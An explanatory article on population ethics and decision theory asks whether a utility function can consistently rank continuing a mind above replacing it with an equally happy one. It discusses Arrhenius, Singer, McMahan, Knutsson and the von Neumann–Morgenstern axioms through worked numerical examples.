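# Whether a utility function can coherently distinguish ending a mind from replacing it with a similar one

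## What is the difference between ending a mind and replacing it?

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its long-running disputes concerns replacement, which means ending one mind and creating another of similar character or equal welfare, without pain, fear or effects on anyone else. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1979 that animals with no awareness of themselves are "replaceable". As McMahan (2025) explains in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, this means that killing such an animal painlessly can be permissible if the killer also causes another to exist, and if the new life contains at least as much good as the rest of the old one would have. Singer later made the same claim about human fetuses and newborn infants, which drew public outrage. He denied that it holds for persons, meaning individuals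 who are self-conscious and to some degree rational, and most people would agree. It is less clear whether anyone can turn that view into a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes, and what else the ranking would commit them to.

### The pure case

Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, reduces the problem to two outcomes. In outcome A, five billion people (the x-people) live for 100 years, and then another five billion (the y-people) live for 100 years. In outcome B, the x-people live for 200 years and the y-people never exist. Everyone has the same welfare per year, and every life is worth living. If a year of such a life counts as one unit, the sums are these:

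| | Outcome A (replacement) | Outcome B (life extension) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 years | 5 billion x-people | 5 billion x-people |
| Next 100 years | 5 billion y-people | the same x-people |
| Number of lives | 10 billion | 5 billion |
| Welfare per life | 100 | 200 |
| Total welfare | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |

Arrhenius thinks many people consider B better. Since the totals are equal, they must be basing that opinion on something else.

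Keeping the totals equal takes care because some goods in a life may not belong to any particular time. Accomplishments and posthumous fame are the usual examples, and Arrhenius stipulates that A and B do equally well on them. Longevity might be another, since living to 200 could have value beyond that of the individual years. Arrhenius leaves that value out of the totals because it is what is in dispute. The totals do include any welfare that people lose when death frustrates their plans, so a defender of B cannot cite the unfinished projects of the x-people in A as a further loss without counting them twice.

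The comparison also works with one person. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong that shares Arrhenius's title, *Life Extension versus Replacement*, contrasts extending an existing person's life by 100 years with creating a new person who will live for 100 years. Arrhenius uses a version from the philosopher John Broome, in which a couple can either prolong their child's life or have another baby. A drawback of this version is that parents have special duties to their existing children. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, whom Arrhenius also cites, suspects that the common reaction to the case reflects those duties. If so, the reaction is about what the parents ought to do and does not settle which outcome is better.

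Pain, fear, grief and broken promises also distort the comparison. Someone who thinks that replacement loses nothing can still object to nearly every real killing, because real killings frighten victims and bereave their friends. Objecting to such a killing does not show that a person thinks the death itself is a loss. Arrhenius therefore stipulates that the choice involves no promises to keep, no extraordinary sacrifice by the person choosing, and no difference in other values such as cultural diversity. Hardly any actual death meets these conditions, so a verdict on a case that does meet them cannot be applied to actual deaths without further argument.

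Nobody is killed in the pure case, either. In A, the x-people die at 100 because nobody extends their lives. Aubrey de Grey, who argues for defeating ageing altogether, denies that there is a moral difference between shortening a life and failing to extend it, and Arrhenius calls that denial especially controversial. Comparing A with B avoids this dispute because the comparison ranks courses of events, not the acts that lead to them.

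### Utility, welfare and outcomes

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose an agent scores no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. LessWrong's *Utility function* explains that doubling all three scores, or adding 5 to each, changes none of the agent's choices. Both changes preserve the order of the scores and the ratio of the gaps between them (here 5 to 3). When the agent chooses between outcomes that are certain, rather than under risk, only the order matters.

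A utility function may represent one agent's preferences, assigning B a higher number than A if the agent prefers B. It may also represent a moral ranking, assigning B the higher number if B is the better outcome, regardless of who prefers it. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, covers both uses by describing utility as the extent to which an outcome is "preferred, or preferable". The two rankings can differ, since a woman may strongly want her own life to continue without thinking that the world would be worse if somebody equally happy took her place.

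Welfare is how well a life, or part of a life, goes for the one who lives it. Arrhenius defines a life as having neutral welfare if it is exactly as good for the person as a life with nothing good or bad in it, and positive welfare if it is better than that. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use "utility" for both a person's welfare and the numbers that represent a person's preferences, and that philosophers now do this too.

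An example from Derek Parfit shows why utility and welfare need separate words. Parfit meets a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never meets the stranger again or hears of the recovery. *Concurrent awareness desire satisfactionism* recounts the case as an objection to the theory that people benefit whenever they get what they want. Parfit's utility function gives the recovery a higher number than the death, yet Parfit's own life goes no better for it. In the same way, someone can prefer B to A while gaining nothing from either, so equal welfare in the two outcomes does not determine how a utility function ranks them.

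Here, an outcome is a whole history of the world, unless the text specifies a momentary state. A momentary state may not show whether people have been replaced. In year 150, A and B both contain five billion people who are doing equally well. If the y-people were similar enough to the x-people, an observer who saw only that year could hardly tell which outcome it belonged to, even though one history contains twice as many lives as the other.

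The total view ranks such histories morally by their total welfare, so one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more. *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey of the field, writes an outcome's value as N × Q, the number of people times their average welfare, and notes that the view does not distinguish between the welfare of existing people and that of new ones. In the pure case the two products are equal (10 billion × 100 and 5 billion × 200), so the total view ranks A and B equally, as do several other theories.

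### When two minds count as the same

Two things are qualitatively the same if they are exactly alike, as two copies of a newspaper may be. They are numerically the same if they are really one thing. Even a perfect replacement for a mind would be only qualitatively the same as the original, not numerically the same. Everyday speech blurs the distinction, as when people say that a friend "became a different person" after an illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that this remark presupposes that the friend still exists and has changed in some important way, whereas numerical identity concerns whether the friend still exists at all.

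A person in one possible outcome can also be numerically the same as a person in another. The x-people who die at 100 in A are the same people who live to 200 in B, and no y-people exist in B. Any argument that the x-people are worse off in A than in B relies on this identity across outcomes.

Many philosophers explain how a person persists through time in terms of psychological relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention later carried out, or a belief or character trait that persists. It comes in degrees because the number of links can vary. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which means connectedness with many links.

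The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) illustrates the need for chains of memory with an eighteenth-century case from Thomas Reid. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty, as an army officer, he remembers the apples and steals an enemy's standard. At eighty, as a retired general, he remembers the standard but has forgotten the apples. If direct memory made someone the same person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. That is impossible, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. Allowing chains of memory removes the problem by linking the general to the boy through the officer.

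The links must also be causal. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later mind is connected to an earlier one only if its states exist in large part because of the earlier mind's states. A y-person who happens to share an x-person's tastes and opinions is therefore similar to the x-person but not connected to them. Philosophers disagree about whether copying the contents of one brain into another would create the right sort of connection.

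### What "coherent" can mean

A critic may call the preference for B incoherent for any of three reasons, and a defender who answers one may not have answered the others.

The critic may mean that the preferences are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as how preferences and related attitudes "cohere together", and sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Consistency in this sense is a modest demand. Suppose somebody prefers extending a life (E) to replacing it (R), prefers replacing it to letting it end with no successor (N), and prefers letting it end with no successor to extending it. A utility function *u* that fitted these preferences would need

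*u*(E) > *u*(R) > *u*(N) > *u*(E),

and no number is greater than itself. If the person gives up the last preference, the scores 2, 1 and 0 will do. Decision theorists state the full requirements as axioms, which also cover choices under risk.

Alternatively, the critic may think that the ranking depends on ill-defined quantities. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, imagines a scientist, Mina, who can create a duplicate of Tutankhamun from the king's DNA and information about his memories and desires. She could instead create Bukayo, a new person whose life would go slightly better. On the total view, creating Bukayo is better. On views that deduct a fixed amount for each separate life, the answer depends on whether the duplicate would resume Tutankhamun's life or begin another one, and so on whether the same-life relation (Thornley calls it biographical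 identity) holds between the ancient stretch of life and the new one.

Some people regard that question as empty, meaning that there is no answer to discover and anyone who gives one is only stipulating how to use the word "life". If they are right, a ranking that depends on the answer is hard to defend, because nobody can make one outcome better than another by stipulation. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument but does not rely on it, and assumes that such questions have answers, even if the answer is sometimes "indeterminate".

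A similar worry applies to welfare, because "equally well off" means nothing unless comparing different people's welfare makes sense. Thornley assumes that it does. Broome mentions that economists sometimes hold the opposite view, and a commenter under the *Life Extension versus Replacement* post won't spend time on such puzzles until someone supplies a method of comparison. If such comparisons make no sense, nobody could set up the pure case, so the problem extends beyond the preference for B.

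The critic may also accept that the ranking is consistent and its quantities are definite, but object that its distinctions are arbitrary. For example, a utility function could score an outcome 1 if it contains an even number of minds and 0 if it contains an odd number. This function is consistent, and well defined wherever there is a fact about how many minds there are, but nobody would think it describes what is valuable. Another commenter under the LessWrong post makes this objection to life extension, and cannot see why a mind that exists by chance should matter more than other minds that would equally like to be alive.

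Thornley is concerned with a different kind of arbitrariness, which the philosopher Theron Pummer calls hypersensitivity, in which a slight difference in one sort of property makes a radical difference in another. A few severed synapses and missing memories might decide whether one life continues or a second begins, and on some theories that would make a large difference to how good the outcome is. The axioms of preference cannot settle whether this is acceptable. Someone who thinks the continuation of a life matters a great deal may reply that whatever decides it also matters a great deal, however small it seems.

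## Which theories say that nothing is lost when a mind is replaced?

The total view ranks the pure case as a tie, and a slightly better-off newcomer is enough to break it. Suppose a woman has 40 good years ahead of her, each worth one unit of welfare. Either she lives them, or she dies painlessly tonight and a new person comes into existence who will live *w* good years. Let *P* stand for all the welfare that the two histories share, including her life so far. The totals are

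she lives on: *P* + 40

a newcomer takes her place: *P* + *w*

and the difference is *w* − 40. If the newcomer will also have 40 good years, the difference is zero and the total view ranks the histories equally. If the newcomer will have 41, replacement is better by one unit. Nothing in either sum stands for the woman's survival as such, so the newcomer's extra year has nothing to overcome.

Getting from this ranking to a duty takes a further principle. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) defines traditional utilitarianism as the theory that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as great a sum of welfare as any other available act. Under that rule, killing the woman is permissible when *w* is 40. When *w* is 41, it is a duty unless the killer could do something better still. Two newcomers with 21 good years each would do as well as one with 42. If longevity has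 a value of its own, the newcomer just needs more years.

### Singer's replaceability thesis

People have used this reasoning to defend eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument, because the farmer who kills one contented animal makes up for the loss by breeding the next. He accepts that the argument follows from the total view, which treats sentient beings rather like receptacles for something valuable. A broken receptacle doesn't matter if its contents go into another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist apart from someone who feels it. The argument does not follow from what he calls the "prior existence" view, which counts only those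 who exist already or will exist whatever we decide.

The argument justifies less than meat eaters might hope. Singer points out that it cannot justify factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be a burden to them. It may also imply that we should replace most human beings with a much larger number of small, happy animals. And it must apply to humans whose minds are similar to those of farm animals. Singer imagines parents who have their children cloned to provide organs. The clones are genetically altered to stay at the mental level of infants, and they live happily until surgeons painlessly kill them. They owe their existence to the demand for organs, just as pigs owe theirs to the demand for bacon, so it is hard to see how Stephen could object without appealing to species alone.

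Singer nevertheless thinks that some beings are replaceable, namely animals that are conscious but have no idea of themselves as existing over time. When such an animal falls asleep it expects nothing, and when it wakes it does not know that it existed before. If someone killed a group of these animals in their sleep and created others like them, then from the animals' perspective this would be no different from sleeping and waking. A person, by contrast, has desires about the future, such as finishing a degree, having children or going on living. Death thwarts those desires, and the birth of somebody else does not fulfil them.

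It is hard to say which animals fall on which side. Lori Gruen, a philosopher responding to the chapter, gives the example of a cow walking towards greener grass. The cow must survive the walk to get what she wants, so even a very short-term desire seems to give her an interest in survival. Singer concedes that the capacity to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that killing a being that anticipates only the near future can be wrong, though less wrong than killing one with long-term plans.

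Singer had earlier tried to protect persons more directly. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) recounts how the first edition of his *Practical Ethics* tentatively applied the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to self-conscious ones. The second edition dropped this combination and tried to get both results from preference utilitarianism alone, the theory that we should maximise the satisfaction of preferences. The protection of persons then depended entirely on their desire to go on living.

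### Hart's objection and the debit view

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that it could. In a review of the first edition, he observed that preference utilitarianism is still a maximising theory and allows other people's preferences to outweigh someone's desire to live. He asked why new preferences, created to take the place of that desire, couldn't outweigh it too. The newcomer will also want to live, and will get what they want.

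Singer replies that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good in itself. Nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. People do walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but they do it for a pleasure they already want. He therefore proposes "a kind of moral ledger" in which each unsatisfied preference is a debit, and satisfying it merely cancels the debit.

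Suppose that the woman's desire to go on living has a strength of 10, and that the newcomer would have an equally strong desire, which would be satisfied. The two ways of keeping accounts give different results:

| | The woman lives on | The newcomer takes her place |
|---|---|---|
| Each satisfied desire is a gain | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Each unsatisfied desire is a debit | −10 + 10 = 0 | −10 + (−10 + 10) = −10 |

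In the top row, Hart is right: the two outcomes are equally good, and replacement would be better if the newcomer had a stronger desire. In the bottom row, the newcomer's satisfied desires add nothing, however strong or numerous they are, and the woman's thwarted desire still counts against replacing her.

An Epicurean would object that death does not frustrate a desire, because it removes the desire along with the person who had it. McMahan answers in a 1992 draft, *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, with a distinction he takes from Bernard Williams. Some desires are conditional and give nobody a reason to stay alive. Someone who wants to scratch an itch, for example, is just as content if the itch goes away. Other desires are categorical and do give a reason to go on living, as the wish to finish a novel may do. If a novelist who valued that wish lost it after a blow to the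 head, losing it would be no substitute for finishing the book. McMahan infers that death is bad in the same way when it eliminates the novelist as well as the wish. An Epicurean can still reply that the injured novelist, unlike the dead one, exists to be worse off, but that reply is part of a more general dispute about whether death can harm anyone.

The debit view also appeals to Singer because it explains why it seems wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to have one who will be happy. The miserable child brings debits that nobody can cancel, while the happy child only brings the balance back to zero. But the view does not protect persons completely. R. G. Frey, another respondent, asks what happens if millions of people intensely want somebody dead. Their desires already exist, so thwarting them leaves debits too. Singer accepts that all desires count at the most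 fundamental level, although he thinks we do best to maintain laws and attitudes that give such desires no weight in practice. He also agrees with a third respondent, Leslie Francis, that credits can outweigh debits. He says the debit view rules out an even exchange of one life for another, but does not show that killing someone to make way for a much better life could never be justified.

### McMahan's case against the debit view

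McMahan argues that the ledger works for conditional desires such as thirst but fails for categorical ones. We begin life with no desires, and acquire categorical desires only as our minds mature. If satisfying a new desire only cancelled the debit that came with it, then on a theory that measures welfare by desires, nothing could make a life good, and the best possible score would be zero. Hardly anyone gets everything they want, so almost everyone would score below zero and it would be wrong to have children, a position called antinatalism.

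Singer anticipated this problem with the debit view. He imagines a "Peopled Universe" of several billion people who live rich and happy lives but die with some desires unsatisfied, and a "Nonsentient Universe" that never contains any feeling. On the debit view, the empty universe is better. Singer finds it obvious that the peopled one is better, but he admits that he has no argument that would persuade someone who denies it, and that a preference utilitarian could attribute our reluctance to prefer the empty universe to an evolved instinct to reproduce.

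McMahan thinks the debit view begs the question if it counts new desires as good because they are means to satisfying an old one, the desire to keep having a good life. On the debit view, a good life can consist only in satisfying the desires one already has, and nobody would want new ones that risked frustration and offered no prospect of gain. He also cites Bertrand Russell's remark that people who can gratify every whim without effort are often unhappy, because happiness requires being without some of the things one wants. If Russell is right, an unsatisfied desire is not always a privation.

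To avoid antinatalism, Singer adds a second kind of value. On his view, pleasure, love, friendship and knowledge may be good whether or not anyone already wanted them, and they can justify creating people even though some of their desires will go unmet. McMahan replies that if these goods justify creating people, they also justify replacing them.

Invented figures show how creating enough new lives can make up for a killing. Suppose that one unit of frustrated desire counts as much as 10 units of this independent value, and that an ordinary new life contains 100 units of independent value and 4 units of frustrated desire. Creating such a life does 100 − 40 = 60 units of good. Suppose also that killing a man would frustrate 50 units of desire to live and deprive him of 40 units of independent value. Killing him then does 500 + 40 = 540 units of harm. Creating nine new lives would exactly offset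 that harm, and creating ten would more than offset it.

Giving frustrated desires more weight protects the man better, but it also makes births harder to justify:

| Weight of one unit of frustrated desire | Good done by creating one ordinary person | Loss from killing the man | Newcomers needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 540 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,040 | 53 |
| 25 | 0 | 1,290 | no number is enough |
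| 30 | −20 | 1,540 | no number is enough |

At a weight of 25, ordinary new people can't outweigh the man, but only because creating an ordinary person no longer does any good. Exceptionally happy new people still could. To prevent that, Singer would have to give existing preferences lexical priority, so that no amount of independent value could make up for a frustrated desire. Then nobody should have a child who will die with even one serious wish unfulfilled. So McMahan concludes that Singer can avoid antinatalism or the replaceability of persons, but not both.

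The dilemma assumes that independent value adds up without limit. If it had a ceiling of 400 units, no number of newcomers could make up for thwarting the man's desire, which is worth 500. But each newcomer's frustrated desires would still subtract 40 units, so once the world was close to the ceiling, every further ordinary birth would make it worse, which implies antinatalism for crowded worlds.

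### Why the Non-Identity Problem does not help

Singer takes another argument for counting possible people from Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect that will seriously reduce the child's quality of life, and that a harmless pill would cure it, but she does not take the pill. Another woman learns that if she conceives now, her child will have the same defect, and that if she waits three months she can have a child without it, but she does not wait. Her child has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited, so the child cannot complain of being worse off (the Non-Identity Problem). Parfit and Singer think that the two women act equally wrongly, and Singer takes this to show that we must give weight to the interests of people who will exist only if we choose to create them. He regards that as a step towards replaceability.

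McMahan grants the verdict on the two women but denies that it leads to replaceability. Each woman will have one child whatever she does, whereas replacement increases the number of people who ever live, as it does in Arrhenius's pure case. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Both acts provide 60 more years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong, and Parfit never said they were.

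Parfit's verdict also conflicts with Singer's theory. If the two women act equally wrongly because the child's identity does not matter, then a benefit to an existing person should count for no more than an equal improvement made by creating one person instead of another. But Singer gives extra weight to benefits that an existing person already wants. McMahan points out that Singer cannot keep that priority and also accept Parfit's equality as a general principle.

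The Non-Identity Problem counts against the prior-existence view. Singer applies it to climate policy. If we keep burning fossil fuels, different people will meet and have children, so the worse-off people of later centuries would not have existed without the policy. As long as their lives are worth living, a view that considers only those who will exist anyway gives us no reason to object. We may well have to compare the lives of people who might exist, but that does not by itself show that creating one of them makes up for killing someone who already exists.

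### Impersonal and individual-affecting reasons

McMahan argues more generally that whether a version of utilitarianism makes persons replaceable depends on the kind of reasons it uses rather than on its theory of welfare. An impersonal reason is a reason to bring about more good, no matter whose life it occurs in. A "narrow individual-affecting" reason is a reason to make things better, or avoid making them worse, for someone who exists or will exist whatever one chooses. Singer later abandoned preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, which measures welfare by pleasure and pain. If McMahan is right, this change made no difference to whether Singer could treat persons as replaceable.

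The claim can be tested by combining each theory of welfare with each form of reason:

| Theory of welfare | Impersonal reasons | Narrow individual-affecting reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Persons are replaceable | Persons are not replaceable |
| Desires, with satisfied new ones as gains | Persons are replaceable | Persons are not replaceable |
| Desires, on the debit view | An ordinary newcomer cannot make up for a thwarted desire to live | Persons are not replaceable |

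The first two rows support his claim. The debit view is the exception, because it rules out an even exchange while keeping the reasons impersonal. His claim therefore depends on his argument against that view.

It also holds only for persons. A sleeping animal may have pleasures ahead of it but no desires about the future. If welfare consists in pleasure, killing the animal is objectionable on the narrow view. If welfare consists in satisfying the desires one already has, the animal loses nothing by dying, whether or not it is replaced. This desire theory has trouble with human beings too. As McMahan noted in 1992, it seems to imply that death can be bad for an infant who is awake but not for one who is asleep, and it leaves out most of what a teenager with no interest yet in middle age would lose by dying.

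A desire theorist could count the desires the teenager would have formed later. But then failing to create a person would usually be worse than killing one, since it prevents a whole lifetime of satisfied desires and not just the remainder. The theorist could avoid this by counting future desires only when they belong to somebody who exists anyway. This makes the reasons individual-affecting, which supports McMahan's claim that the form of the reasons is what matters.

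The word "narrow" is essential, because many views that philosophers call person-affecting do allow replacement. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, compares three possible futures, with welfare measured over whole lives:

| Future | Humans alive now (8 billion) | Future humans (1 trillion) | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | none |
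| Humans with servants | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each |
| Replacement | 10 each, because they die early | never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |

Views that consider only the people alive now, or only those who will exist in every future, favour humans with servants over replacement. Several other person-affecting views favour replacement, including one that minimises the total harm to individuals. A theory can therefore give weight to what happens to particular people and still imply that we should kill them to make way for others.

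Narrow views avoid this, but they imply that there is no reason, apart from the effects on others, against creating somebody whose whole life will be misery, because nobody would be better off if that person never existed. McMahan and Singer both reject narrow views for this reason.

### Numbers, and constraints against killing

McMahan accepts both kinds of reason. He believes that there is a reason to create happy people, but a considerably stronger reason to give an individual a benefit in which they already have an interest. That interest is stronger when the individual has closer psychological ties to their own future. Persons usually have close ties, but newborn infants and late fetuses have hardly any, so McMahan accepts a limited form of replaceability. If a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the resulting life short and poor, he thinks the woman has a moral reason to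 end the pregnancy and conceive a different child.

A person's interest in living will almost always outweigh the reason to create one better-off person, but it won't outweigh the reasons to create a large enough number of them. If saving a life counts for a thousand times as much as creating one of equal value, then creating 1,001 such lives outweighs saving one. McMahan found the same difficulty in Singer's theory, and it is among his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

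McMahan adds a deontological constraint, a moral rule against doing certain things even when doing them would produce more good. This one forbids killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He holds that the constraint is stronger for beings with greater psychological capacities, so it protects infants and animals less. He thinks replacing a person could be permissible in sufficiently extreme conditions, but he is content to say that such conditions never arise in practice.

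A constraint of this kind limits what people may do but does not rank outcomes. McMahan can say that it would be wrong to kill one person so that a million others might live, while agreeing that the history with the million is better. The constraint does not apply to Arrhenius's pure case, which involves no killing. A defender of the constraint also could not capture it by giving each killing a large negative value in the ranking, because that would favour committing one murder to prevent two, which the constraint is supposed to forbid. So anyone who thinks that replacement makes the *outcome* worse needs some other explanation.

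### Replacing everyone

A total view that allows replacing one mind also allows replacing billions. In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on the planet, and replace them with genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines, which would slightly increase total future welfare. In Suboptimal Paradise, the existing population has no suffering, and the replacements would again have slightly more total welfare. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases. Dale Jamieson reported in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly because of a similar argument.

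Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering. Critics often dismiss the theory because it would approve of painlessly destroying the world. Under this theory, a painless death loses nothing even if nobody replaces the person who died, and adding a replacement who will ever suffer makes things worse. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians are in no position to object. Killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, whereas extra happiness seems far too weak a reason to kill.

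Some critics of the total view have applied the argument to the existing world economy. People in rich countries are perhaps only slightly happier than people in poor ones, but consume far more. If so, a believer in the total view should want to kill most of the rich, sparing the farmers and scientists, and let the poor multiply in their place. The believer should also prefer to kill whole families and communities at once, so that nobody is left to mourn.

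The simplest answer is that the premises are false. Rich countries pay for much of the world's technical progress and foreign aid, and their farmers and scientists depend on thousands of products that other people make. Anyone who began such a programme would also meet resistance and destroy the trust that cooperation needs. This is a good reply to the economic version, but it doesn't answer Suboptimal Earth, where the extra welfare is part of the case.

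Utilitarians can also argue that the best way to maximise welfare is to become the sort of person who would never consider mass killing. Knutsson replies that this concerns which dispositions people should cultivate and leaves the standard of right action unchanged, so the killing would still be right if it produced the greatest total welfare.

Other philosophers present replacement as attractive. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö hopes that wiser and happier beings will succeed us, beginning with genetically improved humans and ending with blissful robots throughout the universe. Knutsson, who translates the passage, notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual succession in mind. If people willingly make way for their successors, their replacement thwarts no desire to live and breaks no constraint against killing. But the total view ranks a peaceful succession and a massacre equally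 if they produce the same sum of welfare, so the appeal of the peaceful version is not evidence for the total view.

Someone with several moral commitments can say that, in a universe with billions of galaxies, leaving one to the existing population would deprive the newcomers of almost nothing, and that refusing would be fanatical. A pure total utilitarian cannot say this, because the last galaxy's contribution to the total, however small, is greater than zero.

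Some utilitarians accept that nothing is lost when a mind is replaced, because they think only experiences matter, not whose they are. Suppose that something vaporised you in your sleep and a perfect copy appeared in your bed a millisecond later. If nothing would be bad about that, they argue, then identity has no importance in itself. On a more radical version of this view, nobody persists from one day to the next. The person who wakes up tomorrow is then as much a newcomer as a replacement would be, so there is no continuing individual to protect under the narrow view.

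But a perfect copy has your memories, plans and character, unlike an ordinary newcomer. Someone could accept that the copy is as good as survival but deny that a stranger with equal welfare is, because psychological connection is what matters. Even if neither identity nor connection matters, a new happy life makes up for a lost one only if creating happiness is good, which the debit view denies.

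## Do the rules of rational preference allow a utility function to care about replacement?

Anyone who thinks that replacing a mind loses something wants to rank a history in which the mind continues above one in which an equally happy newcomer takes over. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms about an agent's preferences to work out which rankings a utility function can represent when outcomes are uncertain.

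### The four axioms

The agent chooses between lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome is a lottery with one prize. In plain words, the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are these:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
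- The Archimedean axiom: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery that yields either A or C.
- Independence: an agent who likes B at least as much as A keeps that preference when each becomes a prize in a lottery, with the same probability and the same alternative prize.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function *u* gives each outcome a number and the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum

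*p*₁*u*(O₁) + *p*₂*u*(O₂) + …

where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, but everything else about *u* follows from the preferences.

The axioms restrict how preferences fit together, and none of them is about minds, welfare or survival. Suppose three people all think that continuing a mind is best and ending it with no successor is worst, and score these outcomes 1 and 0. Each person's score for replacement is the chance of continuing the mind, with the worst outcome otherwise, that they consider exactly as good as replacement for certain. If those chances are 100%, 75% and 10%, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.1. The first person thinks replacement loses nothing, the third thinks it is hardly better than no successor, and all three can satisfy every axiom.

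A fourth person may be unable to answer. That violates completeness, but many philosophers deny that rationality requires an opinion on every comparison. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey, who required only that people be able to fill the gaps in their preferences without contradicting themselves. We could represent the fourth person with a set of utility functions, some of which score replacement higher than others do.

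### A worked example

Suppose an agent values keeping mind A at 100. Each swap adds 1 because the new mind will be slightly better off, and each ending of a mind subtracts 5. The agent can keep A, swap A for B, or swap A for B and later swap B for a mind very like A. The scores exclude the final death because it occurs in all three histories.

| History | Start | Gains from swaps | Cost of endings | Score |
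|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Swap to B | 100 | 1 | −5 | 96 |
| Swap to B, then to an A-like mind | 100 | 2 | −10 | 92 |

While A exists, the agent refuses to swap it for B, because 96 is less than 100. If B has already replaced A, the agent refuses to swap B for an A-like mind, because 92 is less than 96. An observer who sees only momentary states will conclude that the agent prefers A when A exists and B when B exists, which looks like a contradiction, or at best a bias towards whatever is already there.

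The observer has treated "a mind like A exists" as one outcome, but it occurs in two histories, and the agent's utilities for them differ by eight units. The agent values the three histories at 100, 96 and 92, so its preferences among them contain no cycle.

Cycles matter because of the money pump, the best-known argument for transitivity. Suppose someone is willing to trade X for Y and Y for Z, but strictly prefers X to Z. A dealer can trade them from X to Y to Z and then charge them a fee to return to X. They end up with X again but less money, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

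A dealer who tries this on the swap agent will lose money. The agent will demand a payment worth at least 4 units for the first swap and another 4 for the second. After both swaps, the agent has a history worth 92 and payments worth at least 8, so it is no worse off than at the start. It also hasn't returned to the start, because two minds have ended. The dealer could still extract money by threatening to swap the minds by force, but that works on anyone who cares about anything. Views that judge an outcome by the harm it does relative to the alternatives are more vulnerable to the dealer, since some of them produce cyclic preferences.

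The reverse ranking is just as consistent. Without the penalty for ending a mind, the histories score 100, 101 and 102, and the agent should swap at every opportunity, as on the total view. The penalty in the example is also finite, so a newcomer who added 6 units would justify the swap. In the example we also assume that we can tell when one mind has ended and another has begun, but chains of gradually altered minds put that in doubt.

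### Protecting whoever exists now

A second agent could refuse the same two swaps for a different reason. At each moment, it cares about the mind that exists then and gives no weight to the ending of minds that are already gone or do not exist yet. Singer's prior-existence view has a similar structure if we reapply it at each moment to whoever is alive.

To separate the two agents, suppose that A will soon die whatever anyone does, and that B will take over. The only choice is whether to replace B later with the A-like mind.

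| Rule, and when the agent applies it | Stop at B | Swap again |
|---|---|---|
| Every ending costs 5, at any time | 100 + 1 − 5 = 96 | 100 + 2 − 10 = 92 |
| Only ending the present mind costs 5, while A exists | 100 + 1 − 5 = 96 | 100 + 2 − 5 = 97 |
| Only ending the present mind costs 5, while B exists | 100 + 1 = 101 | 100 + 2 − 5 = 97 |

The first agent always wants to stop at B. The second agent wants the second swap while A exists but opposes it once B exists. Its preferences satisfy the axioms at each stage, but no single utility function represents both its earlier and later preferences.

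This exposes the second agent to a loss. While A exists, the agent might pay half a unit to book the second swap. Once B exists, it would pay 2 units to cancel that swap. The agent then has the history that stops at B, which it could have had for free, but has lost 2.5 units.

An agent who foresaw this would refuse to pay for a booking that can be cancelled, but might pay for one that cannot. Ulysses made a similar choice when he had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to stay with the sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his choice as wise, given what he could predict, but reports that some philosophers still think him less than fully rational, because his present self had to work against his later self. Binding is more troubling in the swap case because it commits the agent to ending B, whom the agent will by then want to protect, for a gain of one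 unit.

So the charge of inconsistency over time applies to some people who want to protect existing minds, but not to those who assign the same disutility to ending any mind at any time.

### Value at a moment and value over a history

Economists usually value a country's progress by first valuing each year and then combining the results. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, calls the first step a "snapshot" valuation because it covers everyone alive at one time but leaves out the earlier and later parts of their lives.

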